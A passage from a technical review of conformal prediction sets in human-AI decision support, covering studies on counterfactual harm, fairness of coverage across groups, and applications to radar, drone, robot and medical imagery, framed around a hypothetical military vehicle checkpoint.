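No experiment can verify the assumption, because a person can't see the same photograph for the first time with two different lists. A weaker version, interventional monotonicity, requires only that people do at least as well on average with shorter lists that contain the true label. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez checked this by sorting the photographs into five groups by difficulty. Accuracy fell as lists grew, except on easy photographs, which people nearly always labeled correctly. When the researchers deliberately broke this pattern by shuffling right and wrong answers among the lists for every photograph, one of the searches still found an error rate with accuracy only 3.8% below the best.

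The search needs the true label after every answer, so an army would have to run it on labelled photographs before deployment.

### People who would have been right alone

A strict system can raise average accuracy and still make some people wrong who would have been right without it. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (the 2024 paper on harm) calls this counterfactual harm. Under counterfactual monotonicity, it can happen in only one way:

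harm = P(person alone is right, and the set omits the true label)

Suppose operators working alone identify 76% of vehicles correctly, and the sets omit the true label for 10%. If the operators would have recognized 40% of those omitted vehicles on their own, the restriction would cause errors on 4% of all vehicles. The engineer can estimate this figure from answers people gave without help, without causing any of those errors.

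With only the weaker assumption, the engineer gets a range for the harm. When the true label is on the list, people fail no more often than they would alone, so the harm in those cases can't exceed the share that people get wrong alone. In the example, that share is 18% of all vehicles, and the total harm is between 4% and 22%. The range is wide because the weaker assumption is about averages, so the list could still help some people and confuse others.

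To keep harm below a maximum such as 1%, the paper uses conformal risk control, described earlier, with harm as the loss. Longer lists do less harm but make choosing harder, and the paper's tests on recorded human answers confirm a trade-off between increasing accuracy and limiting harm. In the invented table above, an error rate of 1% would keep harm below 1%, but accuracy would be seven points lower than with the best setting.

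This only partly answers the objection, because it makes harm rarer without identifying the cases where harm occurs, and the measure counts a missed tank the same as a missed tractor.

### Leaving out the labels that people confuse

Conformal prediction adds labels to a set in the order of the model's scores. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) shows that this order can be wrong for the person choosing from the set. In the paper's example, three labels have true probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The person never confuses the second label with the third, but often mistakes either of them for the first, and can only guess when the first is the true label.

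A conformal method can offer only the most probable label, the two most probable, all three, or an empty set. Of these, offering all three gives the highest accuracy, 49%. The best possible set contains only the second and third most probable labels. With that set, the person is certain to be wrong in the 40% of cases where the most probable label is correct, but is always right in the other 60%.

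De Toni and colleagues proved that finding the best list is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case, and that even getting reliably close is as hard. They proposed a greedy algorithm instead. For each possible k, it takes the model's top k labels and builds a list from them, repeatedly adding the label that leaves the estimated accuracy highest. It then keeps the best list it found. By that estimate, which combines the classifier's scores with the confusion matrix, the result is never worse than a conformal set based on the same ranking.

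They tested it on the same collection of photographs in 16 categories at four levels of noise:

| Noise | Classifier alone | Simulated person alone | Best conformal set | Greedy list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 90.0% | 90.0% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| Low | 89.5% | 85.9% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| High | 85.7% | 77.1% | 91.9% | 92.5% |
| Highest | 79.2% | 60.3% | 86.0% | 87.4% |

The greedy lists improved on conformal sets by 0 to 1.4 points in simulations that favoured them, because the simulated person followed exactly the choice formula that the algorithm assumed. Real people deviate from that formula, so the small advantage could disappear. In the artificial tasks, where gains were larger, the greedy lists were longer overall than conformal sets but much less likely to include both the true label and the label most often confused with it.

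At a checkpoint, choosing labels to maximize accuracy could prevent operators from reporting a tank, however serious the consequences of missing one. Image B, for example, has scores of 0.35 for carrier and 0.05 for tank. If operators mistake a fifth of carriers for tanks, adding "tank" to "truck or armoured carrier" would lower their predicted accuracy on carriers from 80% to 63%, a loss of about six points over all images like B. Adding it could gain at most five points, because only 5% of those images show tanks, so the method would leave "tank" off the list.

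### Lists that people help to build

An operator who proposes labels before seeing the model's list has some protection against this. The method of Noorani and colleagues, described earlier, limits how often the final set drops a true label that the person had proposed. This also limits harm, but measures it as a share of the cases in which the person had the right answer. (The 4% harm in the earlier example would be about 5% on this scale.) In tests on images, numerical predictions and medical text, the joint sets had higher coverage or were shorter than those of either party alone. These results don't show whether people then chose better from the sets.

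The 2026 version with several rounds did measure people's answers. Noorani and colleagues had 50 people on Prolific estimate how many shapes of one kind a cluttered picture contained, in 20 trials each. People saw the picture for one second and gave a range of three consecutive numbers. A language model that had analysed a noisy copy of the picture replied with its own set. People then looked again for half a second and revised their range. The model replied once more, and they gave a final range. They could ignore the model throughout.

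In one version of the system, people who had started with the right number abandoned it 5.1% of the time when the model kept it in its sets, and 35.3% of the time when the model dropped it. That version had a harm target of 5% and roughly 330 trials, so the 35.3% probably comes from fewer than 20 cases. In another version, people who had missed the right number ended up with it 35.8% of the time when the model supplied it, and 6.4% of the time when it didn't. The pictures on which the model failed may also have been harder for people, which would exaggerate these differences. But Noorani and colleagues assigned people to versions at random, and those whose version had a looser harm target gave up right answers more often.

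These figures support arguments both for and against confinement. About two-thirds of people kept the right number when the model dropped it, and a strict system would have forced all of them into a wrong answer. But among people who had missed the right number, about two-thirds still failed to adopt it when the model supplied it. The companion test on medical diagnosis had no human participants, so it is not evidence about doctors.

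### Sending cases to the right person

When people must choose from the prediction set, the model makes the decision if the set contains one label, and the person makes it if the set contains every label. Straitouri and colleagues note that for some tasks the best sets would all be of these two kinds, which amounts to deferral, where the model handles some cases and passes the rest to a human. According to Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, Babbar and colleagues combined prediction sets with deferral, making their sets smaller by sending some cases to people without a set.

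If several people are available, the prediction set can also help decide whose answers count. In *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, Paat and Shen (2025) first collect an initial answer from each person and discard the people whose answer is outside the set. They then use each remaining person's confusion matrix to find the label in the set that the answers best support. They keep the people who, according to their confusion matrices, give the answer they gave more than half the time when that label is correct. These people then choose from the set, and the majority choice becomes the final answer.

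In simulations using recorded human answers to two collections of photographs, this selection rule did better than choosing people at random or following the initial majority. Its theory assumes that people err independently, and the proof that sets help requires that they never omit the true label. Both assumptions are doubtful at a checkpoint, where fog can cause all the operators to err at once. The rule also removes dissenters. If one of five operators recognizes a disguised carrier but the set contains only "truck" and "bus", the rule removes that operator's vote first.

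### Operators with other information and responsibility

The participants in the strict and lenient trial had only the noisy photograph to go on. An operator who hears an engine or recognizes a driver would find the true label outside the set more often, and this could reverse the result. Leaving the choice open gives higher accuracy than confinement when

α × r > (1 − α) × h

where α is the actual share of sets that omit the true label and r is the share of those cases in which the operator finds it anyway. The term h is the share of the other cases in which the operator leaves the list and is wrong, but would have chosen correctly if confined to it. With an error rate of 5% and an operator who rescues half of the misses, h has to stay below 2.6%, or about one case in 38. Crowd workers evidently didn't manage a balance of this kind.

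The condition is much easier to meet when coverage fails. Under glass blur, Zhang and colleagues' sets contained the true label only 72% of the time, which capped the accuracy of anyone confined to them. The same operator could then wrongly leave the list in up to 19% of the cases where it contained the true label and still do better than under a strict rule. A strict rule therefore depends more on stable conditions than a free choice does.

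Confining operators to the set also creates an accountability problem. Noorani and colleagues assume that people, rather than AI systems, answer for decisions. An operator who believes that a vehicle is a carrier but may choose only "truck" can't reasonably be held responsible for the mistake. The responsibility passes to whoever set the threshold, and the operator's confirmation adds only the appearance of a second opinion to the record.

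Straitouri and colleagues accept that in extreme circumstances an expert should be able to switch the system off. But the operator then has to judge when the system is wrong, which the strict design was meant to make unnecessary. A checkpoint could instead restrict only the label, so that an operator who must record "truck" may still stop the vehicle. The losses assumed earlier were 3 for a needless inspection and 100 for a missed tank, so allowing these stops could reduce the average loss even if most of them were needless.

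## Experiments on who gains and who loses from sets

A display can raise average accuracy without helping on one kind of image, and may even reduce accuracy on it. Using separate thresholds to give hazy images the same 90% coverage as clear ones may not prevent this. In the trials reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), equalizing coverage made the benefits less equal.

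Six hundred people recruited through Prolific took part, 200 in each of three tasks. In the first, people saw a photograph from the FACET collection for one second and chose the person's occupation from 20 options. In the second, they read a short biography from the BiosBias collection and chose the person's occupation from ten options. In the third, they listened to a RAVDESS recording of an actor and chose the emotion from eight options. The cases, not the participants, were grouped, with photographs grouped by the apparent age of the person shown (under 25, 25 to 65, over 65, or unknown) and biographies and recordings by gender.

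Each task had four arms of 50 people. One arm had no help, and the other three each saw one type of set: ordinary conformal sets with a single threshold, conformal sets with a separate threshold for each group, or average-k sets. The screen showed the coverage, about 90% in every case, but no softmax scores. After 20 practice cases, everyone answered 50 that counted. They could choose any label and saw the right answer each time.

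To build average-k sets, the designer pools the softmax scores of every label, right or wrong, across the calibration set and picks the cut-off that leaves k labels per image on average. With 20 labels and a k of 2.5, the cut-off admits the top eighth of the scores. This controls the average set size but does not guarantee coverage, so Cresswell and colleagues adjusted k until coverage reached 90% on separate data. The resulting sets have the same form as conformal sets built on the simple score, because both apply one softmax cut-off to every image. The ordinary conformal sets in these trials used RAPS or a related score instead.

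### How the benefits differed

The measure of unfairness is the difference between the group that gained most and the group that gained least:

gain for a group = accuracy with sets − accuracy without help, both on that group

disparity = largest gain − smallest gain

If sets raised accuracy by ten points on clear images and two points on hazy ones, the disparity would be eight points. A display that helps nobody has a disparity of zero, so low disparity alone is not enough to recommend a display.

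Cresswell and colleagues used odds ratios for their main analysis, from a model that accounts for differences in difficulty and for each person giving many answers. If p is the probability of a correct answer, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the odds ratio is the odds with sets divided by the odds without them. For someone who is right 60% of the time alone, an odds ratio of 1.37 means being right 67% of the time with sets, and 0.91 means 58%. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

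| Group | Average-k | One threshold | Equal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs: younger | 1.19 | 1.34 | 1.37* |
| Photographs: middle | 1.12 | 1.20* | 1.19 |
| Photographs: older | 1.17 | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| Photographs: unknown age | 1.07 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| Biographies: women | 1.91* | 1.46* | 1.91* |
| Biographies: men | 1.42* | 1.63* | 1.44* |
| Recordings: women | 1.32* | 1.34* | 1.43* |
| Recordings: men | 1.30* | 1.36* | 1.12 |

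Sets built with a single threshold for all groups helped most on photographs of younger people, where the model was also most accurate. Equalizing coverage across groups slightly raised that benefit and turned the small gains for the older and unknown groups into apparent losses. On the recordings, sets with a single threshold helped equally with women's and men's voices, so sets do not always create a disparity, but equalizing coverage introduced one.

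The evidence for harm to any one group is weak. Neither of the odds ratios below 1 was significant. Older people appeared in only 91 of the 1,400 test photographs, so each participant saw about three of these photographs, and each arm produced roughly 160 answers about them. Cresswell and colleagues reported the disparities descriptively and did not test whether equal coverage widened them. The disparities were wider under equal coverage on all three tasks, as they had predicted in their preregistration, but this would happen by chance one time in eight if equal coverage made no difference.

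### Why equal coverage can widen the gap

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that one threshold gives 95% coverage on clear images and 70% on hazy ones. To bring both to 90%, the engineer has to lengthen the lists for hazy images and shorten those for clear ones. If people choose worse from longer lists, this change favors the clear images, where the model was already more helpful.

The first half of this explanation is visible in the sets themselves. In the table, each gap is the largest difference between any two groups. The last column is the highest odds ratio divided by the lowest, so 1 means equal benefit.

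| Task | Sets | Coverage gap (points) | Length gap (labels) | Ratio of odds ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Average-k | 5.8 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| | One threshold | 11.4 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| | Equal coverage | 2.6 | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Biographies | Average-k | 3.3 | 0.01 | 1.34 |
| | One threshold | 2.7 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| | Equal coverage | 0.0 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| Recordings | Average-k | 2.8 | 0.12 | 1.02 |
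| | One threshold | 3.9 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| | Equal coverage | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.28 |

The second half is less certain. Cresswell and colleagues compared the most and least improved groups and found that disparity rose with the differences in average set length and in the share of singleton sets. It was unrelated to the differences in coverage and in how often people chose from the set. But the comparison has only nine points, and the three with equal coverage also have the widest length gaps on their tasks. Any other side effect of separate thresholds would produce the same pattern.

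The biographies also include an exception, in which average-k sets were almost exactly as long for women as for men, yet the disparity in benefit was as large as with equal coverage. This could be chance, or women and men may have differed in how many of their sets had a single label, which average length would not show.

The effect also depends on who reads the list. The expert verifier in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* would be equally accurate with short and long lists if their coverage were equal.

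### Objects that the model handles badly

The earlier trial by Cresswell and colleagues, which compared sets with top-3 lists, showed a similar problem across kinds of object. The model's accuracy varied more between the 20 kinds than people's (a standard deviation of 13.4 points compared with 7.8). The model did badly on bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and cellphones, and people with conformal sets tended to do worse on these than people without help. The model did better than people on backpacks, books, candles and sandals, and people with sets improved on these, sometimes beating both the model and unaided people.

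This analysis was not preregistered, and each class accounts for only about a twentieth of the answers. Still, it suggests that people don't reliably correct a model's errors on the classes it handles poorly. If the classifier often mistakes armoured carriers for trucks, an operator who would have recognized a carrier without help may accept "truck" from the list.

### Equal length as a remedy

Cresswell and colleagues recommend aiming for the same average set size in every group, or the same share of sets with only one label. The engineer would still need a separate threshold for each group, chosen so that sets average, say, two labels in every group. Unlabelled images are enough for choosing the thresholds, because the labels in a set can be counted without knowing which is correct, but checking coverage afterwards requires labelled images.

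The cost is unequal coverage. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Burden of Achieving Fairness in Conformal Prediction*, proved that equal coverage and equal length can't in general both hold. If the easy group needs λ_e labels on average for 90% coverage, the hard group needs λ_h, and the engineer gives both a length λ in between, then

coverage gap ≥ κ_e × (λ − λ_e) + κ_h × (λ_h − λ)

where κ is the least coverage that one more label on the average list adds in that group. Suppose clear images need 1.2 labels and hazy ones 3.0, the common length is 2.0, and each label is worth at least five points. Coverage is then at least 94% on clear images and at most 85% on hazy ones.

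In the test on the FACET photographs, equalizing set length moved coverage by 2.0 percentage points from the level with separate thresholds. That figure is a root mean square weighted by group size, so a small group can lose much more. A group with 5% of the cases could in principle fall almost nine points below that level without pushing the figure above 2.0.

The 2024 trials did not test sets designed to have equal length in every group. The average-k arm fixed the average length over all images together, not within each group. On the photographs, set lengths differed more between groups in this arm than with one threshold. The benefits were more equal, but partly because the sets helped less with the younger group.

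The closest follow-up, *Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), repeated the three tasks with language models in place of people and added a fourth, predicting income from census data with race as the group. Equal coverage again produced more disparity than one threshold on all three original tasks, but the size of the disparities differed a lot from the human results. On the recordings, the most-helped group gained 79% more in odds than the least-helped with equal coverage, compared with 28% for people. On the biographies, the disparity was almost the same with equal coverage (8.1%) as with one threshold (6.9%), whereas the human results had shown a clear difference between the two methods.

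Liu and colleagues also tested two methods that tend to keep list lengths similar. One caps each list's length and lets coverage vary. It had the lowest disparity on the photographs and biographies, but its lists were longer on average and improved accuracy less. The other, label-clustered conformal prediction, sorts labels into clusters of similar difficulty and gives each cluster its own threshold, which is the same for every age, gender or race. It offered the best balance of fairness and usefulness.

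Methods with a smaller length gap tended to show less disparity on all four tasks, while those with a smaller coverage gap tended to show more disparity. These trends are based on five methods per task. The analysis also adjusts for how often the language model answered from the list. The list affects that rate, so the adjustment may remove part of the effect being measured. Liu and colleagues present the method as a low-cost first check before trials with people.

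Researchers have not agreed on a fairness standard. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) cites the human trials as a reason to look for other definitions of fairness, while *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026) still treats equal coverage as a practical compromise. The studies by Liu and by Gao both share authors with the original trials, and neither recruited people, so the human finding has not yet been independently replicated.

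### Sensors, weather and vehicle types

None of these trials grouped cases by sensor, weather or vehicle type. The mechanism could plausibly apply to weather, since haze makes images harder for both models and people. But a checkpoint has only five labels, which leaves less room for set lengths to differ. Young and old people also have a claim to equal treatment that doesn't extend to images taken in different weather. An army would care about the total harm from mistakes in fog and clear weather, even if the display helped more in one than in the other.

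That harm may also be a reason for longer lists. The trials measured how often operators named the object correctly, but an operator who can't choose between "truck", "armoured carrier" and "tank" can still stop the vehicle. Under the losses assumed earlier, a long list that prompts an inspection could be more useful than a short one that makes naming easier. An engineer who shortened the lists for hazy images to make all lists the same length could remove the warning that a long list gives.

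Comparing sensors by average list length can also mislead when they work in different conditions, a problem that Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyse for demographic groups in *Tilted Mondrian*. Suppose camera A's lists average 1.4 labels by day and 3.2 at night, while camera B's average 1.2 by day and 3.0 at night. A's lists are longer at both times, but if A takes 10% of its images at night and B takes 50%, the overall averages are 1.58 for A and 2.10 for B. Equalizing these averages would mean lengthening A's lists or shortening B's, which would widen the gap both by day and at night. Gao and colleagues' method splits the overall difference of −0.52 (A minus B) into +0.20 from the cameras and −0.72 from the mix of day and night images. They also show that equal coverage across groups can leave large coverage gaps within each group, so 90% coverage for each camera doesn't imply 90% at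 night.

Vehicle type differs from all the groups in the human trials because the system doesn't know it in advance, so a separate threshold for carriers also lengthens the lists for many trucks, which are easier to identify. None of the human trials tested separate thresholds for each label. Label-clustered sets come closest, but Liu and colleagues measured their benefit by age, gender and race, not by label. To measure the effect for each vehicle type, an engineer would have to compare operators' decisions on trucks, carriers and tanks with and without the display.

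## Tests on sensor imagery, robots and clinical work

Operators often work with images unlike ImageNet photographs. Labelled examples may be scarce, the sensor may be a radar, and some objects may belong to none of the system's classes. Researchers have built prediction sets for such conditions in work on drones, military radar, railways, robots and medical scans. The results mostly concern the sets themselves, not the decisions of people who read them.

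### Aerial and radar images

Sets can stay short even with a few hundred labelled images. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (Pourkamali-Anaraki, 2025) reports tests on single frames from drone videos, each showing one of seven events: fire, flood, landslide, earthquake damage, traffic collision, construction or ploughing. Each of 50 random splits used 386 images to adapt three existing networks, 261 for calibration and 112 for testing. The table gives average results for a 90% target.

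| Network | Coverage, simple score | Average length | Coverage, APS | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 91% | 1.75 | 95% | 2.48 |
| DenseNet | 90% | 1.84 | 94% | 2.61 |
| ResNet | 89% | 1.62 | 93% | 2.29 |

Random lists would need an average of 6.3 of the seven labels to reach 90%. The set contained only "fire" for one picture of an obvious fire, but both "fire" and "traffic collision" for a collision whose lighting looked like flames.

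The APS coverage is above 90.4%, the most it should average with 261 calibration images and no tied scores, so either ties or the way the software assembled the lists must explain the excess. RAPS lists were slightly longer still. In MobileNet's worst split, coverage with the simple score was only 83%, but with so few calibration and test images, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 3.4 points.

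Every split mixed frames from the same collection, which made the calibration and test images exchangeable. The results don't show what would happen if the drone flew lower or carried a different camera. An engineer could monitor the average size of the sets in the field, which requires no true labels. If sets that averaged 1.7 labels during calibration start to average 2.5, the images have probably become harder. This check fails if the model stays confident on images it gets wrong.

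Radar images are harder to collect. MSTAR, an American collection from 1995, has ten types of target, each centred against grass, so good coverage on it would be weak evidence of good coverage for vehicles among buildings or trees. Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio (2024), in *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR*, studied target recognition with synthetic aperture radar, which builds a detailed image from many echoes as the radar moves. They had little measured data for training and calibration. They corrected the classifier's confidence scores and then used them to build prediction sets at a chosen error rate, so confidence scores and prediction sets can be used together.

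An operator may also have several sensors. Hongzhi Guo, in *Enhancing Multi-modal Automatic Target Recognition using Out-of-Distribution Exploitation (MATRODE)*, uses cameras, infrared, sound, radio signals and radar, with conformal prediction in the models for the individual sensors. One simple way to combine the sensors' prediction sets is to keep only the labels that appear in all of them. If the camera's set is "truck or armoured carrier" and the microphone's is "armoured carrier or tank", only the carrier remains. If both sensors have 95% coverage, the combined set contains the true label at least 90% of the time, even if the sensors tend to fail together. If fog reduces the camera's coverage, the guaranteed coverage of the combined set also falls.

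### Vehicles of an unknown type

When a vehicle's type is missing from the system's labels, even a list of every label is wrong. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, worked out how much this can reduce average coverage:

1 − α − P(new) ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − P(new)

where P(new) is the probability that the next object's label appears nowhere in the data. If 3% of vehicles are of new types, a 90% target guarantees only 87%. If 15% are new, coverage can't exceed 85%, however long the lists are. In their own example, with 100 past cases and an even chance that the next label is new, coverage is at most 50%.

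The display may not warn the operator when an object fits none of the known labels. Softmax scores must add up to 1 across those labels, so a missile launcher could get a score of 0.97 for "truck" and a prediction set containing only that label.

Xie and colleagues add a placeholder called a joker to the list to stand for any label not seen before. Their method first tests whether the object's label could be new and includes the joker unless the test rules this out. It then adds the likely known labels. The method splits the allowed error rate, α, between the two steps. With an α of 0.1, for example, an engineer might allow 2% for new objects whose lists lack the joker and 8% for known objects whose lists lack the true label.

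The test is related to the Good–Turing estimator, which uses the number of types seen exactly once to estimate how often new types will appear. If 20 of the last 1,000 vehicles were the only ones of their type, about 2% of the next vehicles should be of new types.

The joker could help an operator, since "truck or unknown" is a reason to look again. But Xie and colleagues still assume exchangeability, so their guarantee covers rare types that occasionally appear in ordinary traffic, not a new vehicle that an enemy later brings to the front.

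### From simulated to real images

An army may have to train its classifier on simulated images of vehicles it can't photograph. In *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues studied the shift from simulated to real images for a search-and-rescue (SAR) robot. The robot's classifier labels small patches of an image as one of four kinds of terrain or as background. They calibrated it on simulated images of a disaster arena and tested it on photographs of the real arena.

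The classifier was right on 58% of the real patches, and its confidence scores were about 40 percentage points too high. Ordinary conformal sets listed all five labels for every patch, simulated or real. The classifier gives nearly all of the softmax score to one label, right or wrong, so for 87% of the calibration patches the running total in APS was close to 1 by the time it reached the true label. The threshold therefore came out at 1, and every label met it. Weighting the calibration cases to match the real images made no difference, because the problem came from the scores, not the change of images.

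ACI, which adjusts the error rate after each outcome, did better. At a 90% target, it covered 90.7% of the real patches with an average of 3.5 labels. This is a modest result, because listing every label for 78% of patches and only the top label for the rest would give about the same coverage with an average of 4.1 labels. ACI also needs the true label after each patch, which a robot in the rubble would rarely get.

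Correcting the confidence scores worked better than using the ordinary sets. Temperature scaling, fitted on simulated images, reduced the calibration error on real images from 0.403 to 0.067. With this classifier, an operator would have learned more from one corrected score than from a list of all five labels. The finding may not generalize, because the real patches came from only 72 photographs of one arena.

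The same correction, temperature scaling, raised a second model's calibration error on real images from 0.035 to 0.642. This model marks out areas of an image and labels them. Its low error before the correction was misleading. The model was right on 98.5% of the real pixels that counted towards its accuracy, but it had labelled only 1% of all pixels, compared with 6% in simulation. An engineer who looked only at accuracy and calibration error would not notice that the model left nearly all of the scene unlabelled.

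### Missed objects and uncertain boxes

The checkpoint's images show one vehicle each, but a drone's image may show none or many. A detector has to find each vehicle and draw a box around it before a classifier can list its possible labels. A coverage rate for those lists leaves out any vehicle the detector missed.

Conformal risk control, described earlier for costly omissions, can limit such misses. The loss for an image could be the share of its vehicles that have no box. The engineer lowers the minimum score for keeping a box until the guaranteed average loss is within the target. The maximum loss for an image is 1, so 1 replaces the 100 in the earlier formula. The invented figures below are for 199 calibration images.

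| Score a box needs | Total loss | Guaranteed average loss | False boxes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21 | 11% | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 13 | 7% | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 5% | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 3% | 2.6 |

For a target of 5%, the engineer would choose 0.2 and accept nearly one false box per image. The method does not limit false alarms, so a detector that draws boxes everywhere would also meet the target. The loss chosen here also counts missing a column of twenty tanks in one image the same as missing a single truck in another.

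Boxes can also be in the wrong place. *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023) applied conformal methods to trackside signals, where a box that is too small may cut off the lit lamp. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023) later added risk control.

An engineer can add a safety margin to each predicted box, based on how far the true signal extends beyond the box for each calibration signal that the detector found. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), which applies the idea to runways seen from aircraft, distinguishes methods that do this for each side from methods that treat the box as a whole. Setting four separate margins limits the error rate to 2.5% per side if the total is to stay within 10%, and this takes at least 39 calibration boxes. A single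 margin for the whole box needs only nine, but it enlarges every side by the same amount. If that margin is 12 pixels, the enlarged box should contain the entire signal for 90% of the signals that the detector finds.

The separate error rates add up. A system that misses 5% of vehicles, misplaces 5% of boxes and omits 5% of true labels could fail on as many as 15% of vehicles.

Another option is to show several outlines of the same object. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation* (2026) describes a method that takes one pixel and returns a set of possible outlines for the object there. The set counts as correct if at least one outline overlaps the true one closely enough, where overlap is the area the two outlines share divided by their combined area. For vehicles, the target was 90% coverage at an overlap above 0.842, and actual coverage was close to 90%. A single best outline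 had lower coverage. Because the method needs a starting pixel, it does not help with vehicles that nobody has noticed.

### Robots that ask for help

A prediction set can also determine when a system should interrupt a person. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), a language model plans a robot's actions. If someone tells the robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls, the instruction is ambiguous. The system, called KnowNo, works as follows:

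1. The language model writes several possible next steps as the options of a multiple-choice question.
2. The model gives each option a score.
3. A conformal threshold removes the unlikely options.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

The multiple-choice format avoids a problem with free text, where the model's probability for one action is spread over many ways of wording it.

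The aim is to reach a chosen success rate with as little human help as possible. If the set contains the right step, the robot either carries it out or gets it from the person, so the success rate is at least as high as the coverage. This assumes that people always answer correctly. If the robot asks in 40% of cases and people answer 5% of those wrongly, success can fall by two percentage points. Success also falls as tasks get longer. Five steps with 95% coverage each would all succeed only 77% of the time if errors were independent. An engineer can avoid this by calibrating on whole tasks, using the highest nonconformity score among each task's right steps.

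At a checkpoint, the same rule would let the system decide images with singleton sets and send the rest to the operator. All of the misses could then be among the automatic decisions, as they could among the passed vehicles in the earlier example. The operator would not see Image D, whose set contains only "truck" despite the 14% chance of a tank.

The operator could also be interrupted too often. Argüello Ron and colleagues recommend referring every terrain set that does not contain exactly one label. But with sets averaging 3.5 of the five possible labels, at least 63% of patches would need a referral.

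Later planners are designed to make the model's confidence a better guide to when the robot needs help. *LBAP* (2024) also checks whether each step is feasible. For example, if only one bowl is within reach, the robot may not need to ask which one to use. *Introspective Planning* (2024) is likewise meant to match the robot's uncertainty to the ambiguity of the task.

The person doesn't need to see a set for any of this, since the robot could just ask for instructions. A confidence score below a fixed threshold could also trigger a request, though not always in the same cases. With the earlier cut-off of 0.15 for including a label in the set, scores of 0.82 for truck and 0.16 for carrier lead to a request because both labels are included. Scores of 0.80 for truck and 0.05 for each of the other four vehicles do not, even though the top score is lower, because only truck is included.

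### Medical images

Like the checkpoint, medicine has scarce examples and some mistakes that are much worse than others. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that because the usual guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size, it may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on sets that are too small. With nine patients in the calibration set, for instance, a hospital can formally claim 90% coverage, but there is a 13% chance that its true coverage is below 80%.

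Showing that severe errors are rare takes a lot of data. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) presents a method that builds prediction sets and chooses actions to limit severe errors, then tests whether the data support a claim that the rate of such errors is below a given limit. Two of three imaging tasks passed at a limit of 5%, and none passed at 1%. There were too few severe cases to support the claim at 1%, even if the method had made no errors.

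If a test finds no errors, 59 severe cases are enough to show with 95% confidence that the error rate for such cases is below 5%, but showing that it is below 1% takes 299. Testing several claims at once raises both numbers. If tanks are 1% of the traffic, an army would have to label about 30,000 vehicles to collect 299 tanks.

Doctors might use a set to rule out a dangerous condition, as an operator might rule out a tank. This calls for a separate threshold for each label. Suppose the sets omit "tank" for at most 1% of tanks, tanks are 1% of traffic, and 80% of sets omit "tank". The chance that a vehicle whose set omits "tank" is a tank is then at most 0.01 × 0.01/0.8, or about one in 8,000. This figure rises if tanks become more common or harder to recognize.

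Conformal prediction can also use a separate threshold for each patient group. *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) cites work by Lu and colleagues that used this approach on skin images and maintained coverage across demographic groups. The trials with crowd workers suggest that equal coverage does not ensure equal benefit, and coverage figures alone can't show whether doctors diagnose better with prediction sets.

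### Military operators

None of these studies of radar, drones, detectors, robots and medical images provides evidence on how military operators decide with prediction sets. An operator at a checkpoint may have seconds to act, may face deliberate deception and may have to answer for a death. Coverage results do not show how prediction sets work under those conditions.

Argüello Ron and colleagues relate their findings to civilian rules and guidance. They discuss two articles of the European Union's AI Act, one on helping users interpret a system's output and one on accuracy and robustness, and advice on evaluating AI from the US standards institute NIST. They recommend reporting a model's accuracy and calibration together with the share of the scene it labels and the coverage and length of its sets. The AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so an army that wanted suppliers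 to report these measures would have to require it in its contracts.
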